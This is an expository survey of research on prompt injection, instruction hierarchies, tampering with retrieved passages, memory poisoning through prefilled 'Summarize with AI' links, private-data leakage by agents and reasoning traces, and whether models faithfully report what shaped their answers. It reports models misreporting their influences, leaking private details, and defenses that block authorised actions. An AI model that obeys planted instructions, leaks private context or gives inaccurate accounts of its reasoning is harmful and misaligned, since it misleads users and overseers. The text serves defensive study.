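Someone who is allowed to give the assistant instructions can still be wrong about the facts. The employee can give the assistant tasks, but if she insists that the old leave policy still applies, she is wrong and the assistant should tell her. A law firm's website may explain parental leave law correctly and also contain a line telling the assistant to recommend the firm. The assistant can use the explanation but ignore the instruction.

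Users can also authorize an assistant to follow instructions in a document. If the employee asks the assistant to follow the steps in the company's guide to applying for leave, it should do so, but her request doesn't cover an unrelated order that someone has slipped into the guide. Software can't detect prompt injection just by looking for commands, because many ordinary documents contain them.

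### One stream of tokens

A model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens. Software inserts special tokens to mark where each message begins and which role it has, such as "user" or "tool". These labels don't prevent any text from influencing the model, so the model has to learn in training to treat the same words differently under different labels.

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, and to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher one. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes exercises for teaching this. In each one, a higher-ranked message contains a simple rule, such as answering only "yes" or "no", and a lower-ranked message is written to make the model break it. A short program checks the reply. This training raised GPT-5 mini's score on conflicts between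 developers and users from 0.83 to 0.95, and the model also resisted prompt injection better. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86, and its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

The labels don't fully work, partly because models also judge who is speaking by how the text sounds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to read a text's role from a model's hidden state, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When text that sounded like a user had a "tool" label, the classifiers in three models gave it a 79% to 88% probability of being the user's and a 9% to 18% probability of being tool output. This confusion seems to help attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded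 where the classifiers detected the least confusion and 70% where they detected the most.

Role labels are also coarse. The company's personnel database and a stranger's web page both arrive as tool output. An email that the employee pastes into her own message arrives under the "user" label, although she didn't write it. OpenAI's first Model Spec tried to deal with this by requiring models to treat instructions inside quoted text and attached files as information by default. Thezvi quotes the rule in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

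A mark of origin is more specific than a role label. It could record which website or file a segment came from, when software fetched it and who was able to edit it. But even the old leave policy would have a valid mark of origin, so a valid mark isn't enough reason to believe a text.

A model can disregard a label showing where text came from if the label is itself only text in the context, so some developers enforce rules about origin with software outside the model. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, CaMeL, which can require that an email's recipients come from the user. That rule holds even if the agent follows a prompt injection, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who added an advertisement to the message and left the recipients unchanged.

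### Altering retrieved passages

*In RAG We Trust* (Fasolino, September 2026) measured what happens when an attacker alters passages after a search has found them but before they reach the model. The attacker could do this by breaking into the software that stores search results. In this study, the attacker can't change the model or choose which passages the search returns.

The model was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a laptop. It received three passages per question. The passages came from about 19,600 sentences in a fact-checking dataset and ten passages that Fasolino wrote. There were 49 questions, 12 of them repeats. Software altered the passages by swapping a name (Paris became Madrid), changing a number or inserting a negation. The system prompt told the model to answer only from the context and to say "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient.

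The software could alter a passage only if it found something to change, so it often altered fewer than Fasolino had asked for. The table groups the 1,323 runs by the number of passages the software altered. The first column of results covers only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passages, and the other two cover all the runs. All results are percentages.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answer contained the false detail | Model declined to answer |
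|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| One of three | 35.7 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| Two of three | 54.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| All three | 72.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

Fasolino calls the first measure the "fooled rate", but it counts refusals as well as false answers. With all three passages altered, the model usually declined to answer and seldom repeated the false detail. But declining doesn't show that the model had spotted the tampering. In 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false detail, the model also declined to commit to an answer.

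The exact rates are uncertain. The true figure for three altered passages could plausibly be anywhere from 51.5% to 92%. The rows also contain different mixes of questions, which may explain some of the rise in refusals down the table. The model declined 31.3% of the time in the first row, where the passages were unaltered, but only 12.2% of the time when Fasolino ran every question with the original passages. The first column is less affected because it compares each answer with the model's own answer to the same question.

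Fasolino also ran three comparisons without any tampering, with 147 runs in each:

| What the model received | Correct (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original retrieved passages | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| No passages | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Three true but off-topic passages | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The model scored about six points higher with no passages than with the original ones. The difference is only nine runs, and the runs without passages needed a different instruction, which told the model to use its own knowledge. Still, the passages made the model miss eight questions that it could answer without them, such as which team the American football player Kaepernick played for. The search had failed to find the answers to these questions.

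The model declined to answer in all 147 runs with off-topic passages, even though it knew most of the answers. Fasolino concludes that context replaces a model's knowledge instead of competing with it. But the instruction in this experiment required that, so when the passages were false, the model was only allowed to believe them or decline. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude, GPT and Gemini models mostly rejected a false sentence when told to rely on their own knowledge, so a different instruction might have made tampering much less effective here.

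The study covers one small model and 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known subjects. Nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand. The simple edits sometimes left passages that contradicted themselves, and a model might more readily accept false passages that an attacker had written carefully. A model would also be less likely to notice false claims about facts it never learned in training.

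### Tracing a bad answer

Once someone knows that an answer is wrong, influence scores can help find the text that caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in contexts and scored every source with ContextCite, and the planted instruction scored highest more than 95% of the time. They suggest showing the highest-scoring sources to a person, who can often recognise a planted instruction immediately but would be unlikely to read a whole article looking for one.

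When TracLLM flagged five passages per document in long documents with one planted instruction each, it found 93% of the passages that contained any of the instruction, but only 24% of the passages it flagged contained planted text. Still, when each document had three planted instructions, removing all the flagged passages cut the attack's success rate from between 77% and 96% to 3% or less.

Asking the model which passages it used is faster but easier to sabotage. On one set of questions, GPT-4o's citations identified 88% of the planted false passages. The share fell to 50% when the passages also contained an instruction aimed at its citations.

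Tracing can also identify a person. In an experiment in *PromptLocate* (2025), an attacker disguises instructions as product reviews. Each review belongs to a user account, so finding the planted reviews identifies the accounts that posted them. A false alarm would implicate an innocent customer, which is another reason for a person to read the flagged text.

*PIShield* (2025) points out that tracing can begin only after something has detected the attack. A user or fact-checking software might catch a wrong answer, but perhaps nobody will if it looks plausible. Tracing is also slow. TracLLM takes between six and eleven minutes on long documents, which is acceptable when investigating a wrong answer about leave but no help if an agent has already sent someone's money to a stranger.

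### When a harmless passage looks like an attack

Preventing harm means judging an action before the agent takes it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use influence scores for this:

1. The agent proposes an action that could do harm, such as sending a message or changing a file.
2. A smaller model measures how much the user's request and each outside text, such as a web page, raise the probability of that action.
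3. If an outside text has too much influence compared with the request, another model removes any malicious instructions from it.
4. Software hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading that text, and the agent chooses again.

The test in the third step is:

influence of the outside text > influence of the user's request − τ

When the setting τ is zero, CausalArmor flags any text that influenced the action more than the request did. A higher τ makes it flag more. In tests, it stopped nearly all simulated attacks and had little effect on ordinary tasks.

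A harmless text can strongly influence what an agent does. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool. The tool's output has to influence the transfer, because the agent can't make the payment without the number, but the user chose to pay Alice. If the output instead led the agent to pay Mallory, its influence would also be strong, but the user would not have authorised the payment.

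Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases like this and moved one necessary detail, such as the account number, from the user's request to a tool's output. The action stayed the same, and the user had still authorised it. With both scoring models, the action looked more like an attack in all 24 cases. With τ at zero, the verdict changed from "allow" to "flag" in 20 cases with one model and 18 with the other.

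Unauthorised actions scored worse on average, so the scores contain some information about attacks. But the harmless change moved the Llama model's score by 1.18 on average, while the gap between authorised and unauthorised actions was 0.53. A threshold that avoided every false alarm caught 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

These results are for a reconstruction of CausalArmor's score, because its code wasn't available. A false alarm may also do less damage than one would expect from the figures. CausalArmor responds by cleaning the text, and if the cleaning works as intended, Alice's account number stays in place.

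AgentWatcher, from the team behind TracLLM, finds the influential text and then has a second model judge it against written rules. One rule is that instructions necessary for the user's task don't count as prompt injection. In the team's tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, AgentWatcher cut the success rate of attacks from 22% to 1% or less, and the agent's performance without attacks fell only from 73% to 71%. Each check took about eight seconds, so the researchers recommend using it only for risky actions.

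Ahad and colleagues got less encouraging results with AgentWatcher. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, it flagged all 24 authorised actions and all 24 unauthorised ones. Flagging the authorised actions may be correct by AgentWatcher's own standard, since it looks for malicious instructions in the context, and a context can contain one that the agent has ignored. But in the version they tested, a flag cancels the action, so it would also stop the user's legitimate payment to Alice. On 200 inputs from a separate test, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 60% to 28%.

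Ahad and colleagues also tracked what agents did after AttriGuard blocked an action. AttriGuard checks whether an agent would still propose an action if outside text had less control over the agent. In tests where outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and in all nine cases the user didn't get the result they had asked for.

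### Unwanted instructions in memory

A planted instruction can outlast the conversation if the assistant saves it to memory. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to do this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

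Microsoft reviewed links in emails over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses promoting themselves, including health and finance sites and a security company. The count includes every attempt, whether or not it altered an assistant's memory. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour people had reported earlier.

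In Microsoft's demonstration, a fictional website appeared in the assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. A user who opened the list of memories could delete the entry. But if the list showed only the saved sentence, she might assume it was a preference she had once expressed.

A role label wouldn't help her, because the request came through her own input box and so counted as hers. A useful display of the text's origin would show that it came from a link on the company's website, that she hadn't typed it, and what date she clicked the link. Software would have to record this when the link opened the assistant, because afterwards the request looks like any other message from her.

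Suppose she asks weeks later which supplier to use, and the assistant recommends that company. If the reply listed the memory and its origin, she would see that the company had recommended itself. The company might still be the best choice, but she would know to look for evidence from someone else.

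## When context reaches people it was not meant for

An AI model's memory that an employee is pregnant is unsafe if her manager could find out, even if the memory is true and nobody planted it.

Context leakage is the flow of information from the context to a person or system that should not receive it. There are four main routes:

- The answer includes a private detail, and someone other than the user reads it.
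- An agent puts the detail in an email or in a request to another program. As *ArguShield* (2026) points out, an outside tool may receive private information before the model has written any final answer.
- The model repeats the detail in its reasoning, and somebody else can read the reasoning.
- A fault in the service sends one user's information to another user.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that an observer can sometimes infer a secret from a model's harmless replies, even when the model refuses to reveal it.

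### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, in which "context" means the social setting, not the text a model receives. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises the theory as the idea that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for people's roles and purposes, not on a simple division into public and private.

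Suppose the employee asks the assistant to draft an email asking her manager to move a late shift, and the assistant adds that she is pregnant. The theory looks at five features of this flow:

| Feature | In the email |
|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, writing in her name |
| Recipient | Her manager |
| Subject | The employee |
| Kind of information | Health |
| Terms on which she shared it | To get help with leave, before telling her manager |

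The last feature makes the disclosure improper. The same message to her manager would be fine if she had asked the assistant to send it. Telling her doctor would also be fine, because patients normally share such information with doctors. Leaving out the word "pregnant" might not hide the pregnancy, since an email asking how to arrange 16 weeks of parental leave would probably reveal it.

If she reads the draft before it goes out, she can delete the sentence and nothing leaks. An agent with permission to send email might send the draft before she reads it.

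The terms on which someone shared information are also easy to lose. Her saved memory records that she is pregnant and hasn't told her manager, but a summary could shorten it to "User is pregnant". The model would then have the fact without the reason to withhold it.

### What ChatGPT stores about its users

Users don't choose most of what ChatGPT remembers about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They obtained their histories using their right of access under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and then donated them. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the participants.

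ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests worded differently.

GPT-4o then labelled the entries. It found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of them and psychological information in 52%. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 74% of the time for personal data and 93% for psychological information, so the 28% figure is less certain. The psychological category is broad. Nearly three quarters of its entries recorded a desire, which could be an ordinary preference or goal. Others were more intimate, such as one about a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family.

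OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Even so, 35% of participants had health information in their ChatGPT memories.

A stored fact can leak later, because it carries over into conversations where the recipient may be different. Users can't always check what a product has stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five AI products personal details about invented people, then deleted the chats and left memory on. They asked about each detail directly and found that the products had stored more than their memory pages displayed. The gap averaged 21% of the 83 details, partly because Gemini and Copilot displayed none.

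Deletion didn't always prevent disclosure either. When the researchers deleted the chats but kept the memories, ChatGPT revealed the detail in 35.0% of its answers to direct questions. After they also deleted the memories and waited 48 hours, it still did so in 26.7%. Claude's rate fell from 10.1% to 0.6%. OpenAI says deletions can take time to spread through its systems, so a longer wait might have lowered ChatGPT's rate.

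### Messages that include too much

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested whether models leave out memories that don't belong in a message. They invented ten people with about 147 facts each and gave each person about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. For each task, the model received all of the person's memories and wrote the message.

To decide what belonged in each message, GPT-5 judged the facts from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. The researchers scored a fact only if all three judgments were the same, either necessary or inappropriate. This rule excluded more than a third of the facts in a typical task, so the results cover the clearer cases.

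The violation rate is the percentage of facts that a model revealed in at least one message where they were inappropriate, over five attempts at every task. Completeness is the average percentage of the necessary facts that a message included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
| o3 | 38.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4 | 59.1 |
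| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |

GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% only when the researchers ran every task five times. That last figure doesn't mean that a quarter of its messages contained a leak. Small risks add up over repeated attempts, as in PersistBench, where one bad response in three counted as a failure. If a model has a 1% chance of revealing a fact in each message, the chance that it does so at least once in 130 messages is 73%. This build-up matters for a product that someone uses every day, since one disclosure to the wrong person can't be undone.

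The scoring also misses some leaks. The model that checked the messages counted a fact only if the message stated it in full, so a strong hint that someone was pregnant would not have counted.

Models often shared information on the right subject but in too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Stranger leaks included a tenant's suspended nursing licence in a message to their landlord and a withheld bonus in a message to an emergency room.

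When the researchers told GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. They call this trade-off fundamental, but their table suggests that it is fairly weak. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were almost equally complete, yet Qwen3 32B's violation rate was nearly three times as high. Turning on reasoning in another Qwen model also reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness. The standard prompt may have encouraged models to share too much, because it told them that the memories "should be considered" in constructing a response.

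### Agents that can send things themselves

In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on more recent models acting as agents with access to simulated email, documents, calendars and other applications. In one task, someone in human resources asks an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent finds a background check among the files and includes sensitive details from it. The manager is entitled to the update but not to those details.

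The table shows the results, in percent, for five of the 12 agents on 936 tasks. The same model can appear twice because the software that runs it also affects the result.

| Agent | Completed the task | Leaked in one run | Leaked in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1 | 32.5 | 46.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4 | 36.9 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7 | 43.6 | 58.0 |
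| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98.2 | 88.4 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0 | 94.4 | 98.2 |

These rates are far higher than one would expect in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a task only if another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something while doing it. They also worded the requests to encourage agents to share too much, for example by asking for a briefing that the recipient could understand without other documents. The differences between agents are therefore more informative than the rates.

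The researchers checked that agents could complete every task without the private information, so the agents didn't need to leak it to succeed. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code completed nearly as many tasks as Gemini 3.8 Flash and leaked private information on about a third as many tasks as Gemini did. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) also found that agents' rankings for completing tasks and for protecting privacy differed, although no agent consistently limited disclosures to what each recipient needed to know.

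In contrast, *Loose Lips* (2026) found that in conversations between pairs of models, those that completed more of the task also leaked more. Llama models completed the least and leaked the least. A model that says little will tend to score well on privacy and badly on the task, so a low leakage rate is a good result only if the model still completes the task.

Agents in Guo and colleagues' test leaked less of the information that looks sensitive. They leaked 17.1% of credit card details on average, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A filter that looks for card numbers and medical terms would miss many booking details and preferences, and a booking at a maternity clinic can be as revealing as a medical record.

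Stored memories can leak in the same way. In 31.9% of tests, Jarin and colleagues got Gemini to send emails containing details from its memory that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation. Their prompts were adversarial, and Gemini was the only one of the five products that would send email by itself, so the experiment shows that such leaks are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

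### Private details in the reasoning

A model can leave private information out of its answer but still include it in its reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave openly available models the profile of a made-up user, a situation such as booking a restaurant table, and a question about whether to share one item from the profile. The models were supposed to use placeholders instead of the user's real details in their reasoning. Across eight reasoning models, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning contained real details, and no model used placeholders more than 5.4% of the time.

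Whether this counts as a leak depends on who can read the reasoning. If only the employee sees it, a mention of her pregnancy tells her nothing new. The risk is that the reasoning reaches someone else. On average, the models continued their reasoning in the answer 5.55% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to repeat the reasoning, 24.7% of cases revealed at least one private detail that a similar attack on the model's original instructions had missed.

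Longer reasoning reduced improper disclosures in models' answers but increased how often the reasoning itself contained private data. When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers without an improper disclosure rose by about 10 percentage points, and the share of reasoning that contained private data rose by about 12 points. Two of the three models also became less likely to share details that they should have shared.

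The researchers then tried replacing the private details in the reasoning before the model wrote its answer. On average, the share of appropriate details that the models disclosed fell by 8 percentage points, while privacy improved by only 3 points. Some models, including DeepSeek-R1, were no more private afterwards, apparently because they took the details from the original profile rather than their reasoning.

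A later study, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), found the same problem with confidential records about other people. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information only in the reasoning. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B leaked information in 42% of its answers instead of 55%, but 65% of its replies contained a leak in either the answer or the reasoning. Telling models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference. Developers who display or store reasoning therefore need to control access to it as carefully as access to the context.

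### Leaks between users

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat histories. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and later that week confirmed that the bug might also have exposed email addresses and payment information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*.

besthub.dev's *How a Redis Client Bug Exposed ChatGPT Users’ Data* explains the cause. ChatGPT's software used shared connections to fetch stored data. If it cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply could stay in the connection, and the next request could receive it by mistake. Usually this caused an error. But if the leftover data was of the expected type, the software accepted it, even though it belonged to someone else. On March 20, a change to the system increased the number of cancelled requests and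 so made the mistake more likely. Some users could see other people's names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards.

The language model was not involved in this, so training it to be more discreet would not have helped. A log of the model's context would not have revealed the fault either.

Conversation-sharing features add other risks. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Claude conversations had appeared in Google search results. In October, OpenAI fixed a flaw that could have exposed a person's private chats if they opened a malicious shared link, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The researchers who found the flaw had tested it only on their own accounts, so this was not a known leak.

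### When a list of sources gives something away

Showing people what was in the context can disclose private information. When a ChatGPT user shares a conversation through a link, OpenAI leaves out the list of memory sources. Its help page doesn't give a reason, but privacy is an obvious one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT shared links FAQ* warns that anyone with the link can read the conversation and pass it on, and users can't limit access to particular people.

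Suppose the employee shares her conversation about parental leave with a colleague who wants to know the policy. The reply contains only the 16 weeks and the one-year condition. If the list of sources were shared with the reply, the colleague would also see an entry about her pregnancy.

Without the list, though, the colleague can't see that the assistant used personal information, and may take advice meant for the employee as general advice. Omitting the list also doesn't remove private details from the reply itself. If the colleague continues the conversation, ChatGPT saves a copy to the colleague's account, which remains even if the employee deletes the shared link.

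A vaguer list would reveal less, but perhaps still too much. A manager who read "This answer used one health-related memory" could guess that the employee was pregnant. Removing the text of the conversation from a log doesn't solve the problem either. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) describes how an observer can infer personal characteristics from ordinary records of an agent's tool use alone. A log showing that the assistant had looked up the leave policy and then a maternity clinic's opening hours would reveal the employee's pregnancy without mentioning it.

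Explanations can also reveal private context. Suppose the manager asks the assistant why it proposed moving the late shift. If the pregnancy was the reason, a truthful explanation would disclose it, while giving another reason would mislead the manager. The assistant could decline to explain, but if it declines only when the reason is private, the refusal hints that there is a private reason. It is safer to let the employee see the full list of sources and give everyone else the same standard reply, whether or not the assistant used anything private.

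## Whether a model can say what shaped its answer

The employee might also ask the assistant how it arrived at 16 weeks. The assistant might reply that it used the current leave policy. This reply is a self-attribution, a model's statement of which supplied information its answer depended on, and it can be wrong like any other answer.

A faithful self-attribution names all the information the answer depended on and nothing else. Suppose a user writes that she thinks the answer is 16 weeks but isn't sure, and the assistant agrees. Its agreement gives her another reason to believe the figure only if it would have said 16 weeks without her suggestion. If the assistant credited her suggestion whether or not its answer depended on it, she couldn't tell whether she had that second reason.

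### How to test a self-attribution

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions. Each question came with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user writing "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its reply with a line beginning "RELIED ON" that named any supplied information its answer depended on, or said "none".

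The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They labelled each case by this rule:

- **Influential:** the model answered X with the suggestion, and at most once in the four tries without it.
- **Non-influential:** the model didn't answer X with the suggestion, or it answered X at least three times without it.
- **Unscored:** the model answered X with the suggestion and exactly twice without it.

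This definition of influence is narrower than a change in log-probability. A suggestion counts as non-influential if it raises the probability of an answer the model would have given anyway, or if it prompts the model to correct the user. The labels are fairly stable, with 97% to 98% staying the same when the researchers simulated drawing the four answers again.

A model can make two kinds of error. An omission leaves out information that was influential, and a false attribution names information that wasn't. The overall score gives them equal weight:

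balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases named + share of non-influential cases not named)

A model scores 0.50 if it always names the suggestion, never names it or decides at random. GPT-5 mini named 71% of influential suggestions but also 65% of non-influential ones, so its score was ½ × (0.71 + 0.35) = 0.53.

### Results for commercial models

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions. They asked each question once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. The table shows six of the models.

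| Model | Influential suggestions named (%) | Non-influential suggestions named (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31 | 7 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

No model scored above 0.66. Nine of the eleven named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini named it more often, but they also named many suggestions that had not changed their answer. The models wrote the required line in at least 98.9% of replies, so failure to follow the format doesn't explain these results. The rest of the reply rarely mentioned the suggestion's influence either.

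The omission rates are higher than what a typical user would experience, because suggestions seldom changed these models' answers. A suggestion changed Claude Opus 5.5's answer in 126 of about 3,400 replies, and the model didn't mention the suggestion in roughly 113 of those. That is about 3% of all its replies, but a user can't tell which ones.

How often a model names what influenced its answer can also vary greatly with the kind of information. Eight of the models answered 105 questions with an answer key in the system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the key in 92% of the cases where it influenced the answer, but named only 8% of influential user suggestions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never named the key, but it influenced them in only 8 and 14 cases, respectively. The key was labeled as being for grading only, which may have made some models less likely to name it.

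### Training the statement itself

Zhou and colleagues developed a training method called CREDIT, which uses the removal test to produce its own training data:

1. The model answers a question with some supplied information and writes its "RELIED ON" line.
2. The researchers remove the information and collect four more answers, which show whether it was influential.
3. Software replaces the line with a correct one. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise the line says "none". The reasoning and the answer stay as they were.
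4. The model trains on the corrected replies.

No labelling by hand is needed. The table gives balanced accuracy for user suggestions in four open models. The first two score columns come from a test set of 105 trivia questions, and the last comes from the 1,708 questions that the commercial models answered.

| Model | Before | After | After, on the 1,708 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
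| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The last column is the fair comparison with the commercial models' best score of 0.66. Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 when trained on the same lines with the labels shuffled, so the improvement came from the labels, not from practice at writing the line. Instructing the untrained models to name only information that had changed their answer helped little or not at all.

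A crude rule, in which the model names the suggestion whenever its answer matches it, also does well on this test. The rule is usually right about wrong suggestions because a model seldom reaches the same wrong answer by itself. But users can already see whether the answer matches, so the model's statement is useful mainly when it does. In those cases the crude rule scores 0.50. After CREDIT, the four models scored between 0.69 and 0.75 on them in the large set, which is a real improvement, but many of their statements were still wrong.

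Across several kinds of information, the trained Qwen3-8B misreported what it had used in 339 of 2,121 replies, about one in six. Human annotators examined 50 omissions and 50 false attributions. In 48 of the false attributions, the model had credited information it didn't need. For example, when asked how many houses a Monopoly set contains, it credited the user's suggestion of 32, although it had given that answer all four times without the suggestion. In 32 of the omissions, it presented an answer taken from the context as its own knowledge. Without a suggestion, it always said that Patrick Duffy played Bobby Ewing in *Dallas*. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer but wrote "none" when reporting what information it had used.

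CREDIT's training examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The skill carried over to some other kinds of information. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when the answer was in a hidden tag attached to the question, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be a professor. With differently worded versions, the gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to credit either the user or nothing.

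Results for notes in the system prompt barely improved, from 0.62 to 0.63. In another test, the system prompt gave an answer in a plain sentence labelled as context. The trained model adopted that answer almost every time, even when it was wrong, but named it in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the response. This failure would matter most to the employee, because she can see her own suggestion but not the system prompt.

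### What models admit in their reasoning

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals influences that its answer leaves out. They add something to the context that pushes the model towards an answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In an early experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer always came first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the models then favoured the first option in their own answers. Their written explanations did not mention this, and instead interpreted the evidence selectively so that it seemed to support the answer they gave.

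Earlier models wrote out their reasoning only when a prompt asked for it. Later models were trained to reason at length, which raised hopes that their reasoning would show more accurately what shaped their answers. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to prompts. When the models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it less than half the time.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans found some improvement in reasoning models. They measured how often a model mentioned a cue that had changed its answer. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mentioned the cue between 0% and 59% of the time, depending on the cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, mentioned it at most 7% of the time for any cue.

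Whether a model acknowledges a hint also seems to depend on whether the hint helps or harms its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because the model has more to write about when a hint conflicts with its reasoning. Either way, an experiment that uses only misleading hints could make a model look much more open about what influenced it than it is.

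There is little evidence about the newest commercial models, because their makers often hide the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues couldn't see it for any of the eleven models they tested. For open models, recent results are still poor without special training. In one test from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), another model read the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and identified only 12% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer.

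### Why an admission in the reasoning can stop there

Turpin and colleagues later proposed verbalization fine-tuning, which trains models to state such influences in their reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-8B. In each training example where a suggestion had changed the answer, they inserted the sentence "The user suggested X, and that suggestion is shaping my answer here" into the reasoning.

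After training, the model's reasoning acknowledged 80% of influential suggestions and 32% of the others, a balanced accuracy of 0.74. Its final line never named an influential suggestion, so the final line's balanced accuracy was 0.50. The user would have seen "none" even when the reasoning acknowledged the suggestion.

The final lines in the training data don't seem to have caused the gap between the scores for the model's reasoning and its answer. The researchers had kept the model's original final lines, and 59% of those for influential suggestions were "none", so the model could have learned to report no influence in its answer even when its reasoning mentioned one. But when they retrained the model so that it didn't learn from those lines, the scores were almost the same, 0.73 for the reasoning and 0.50 for the answer.

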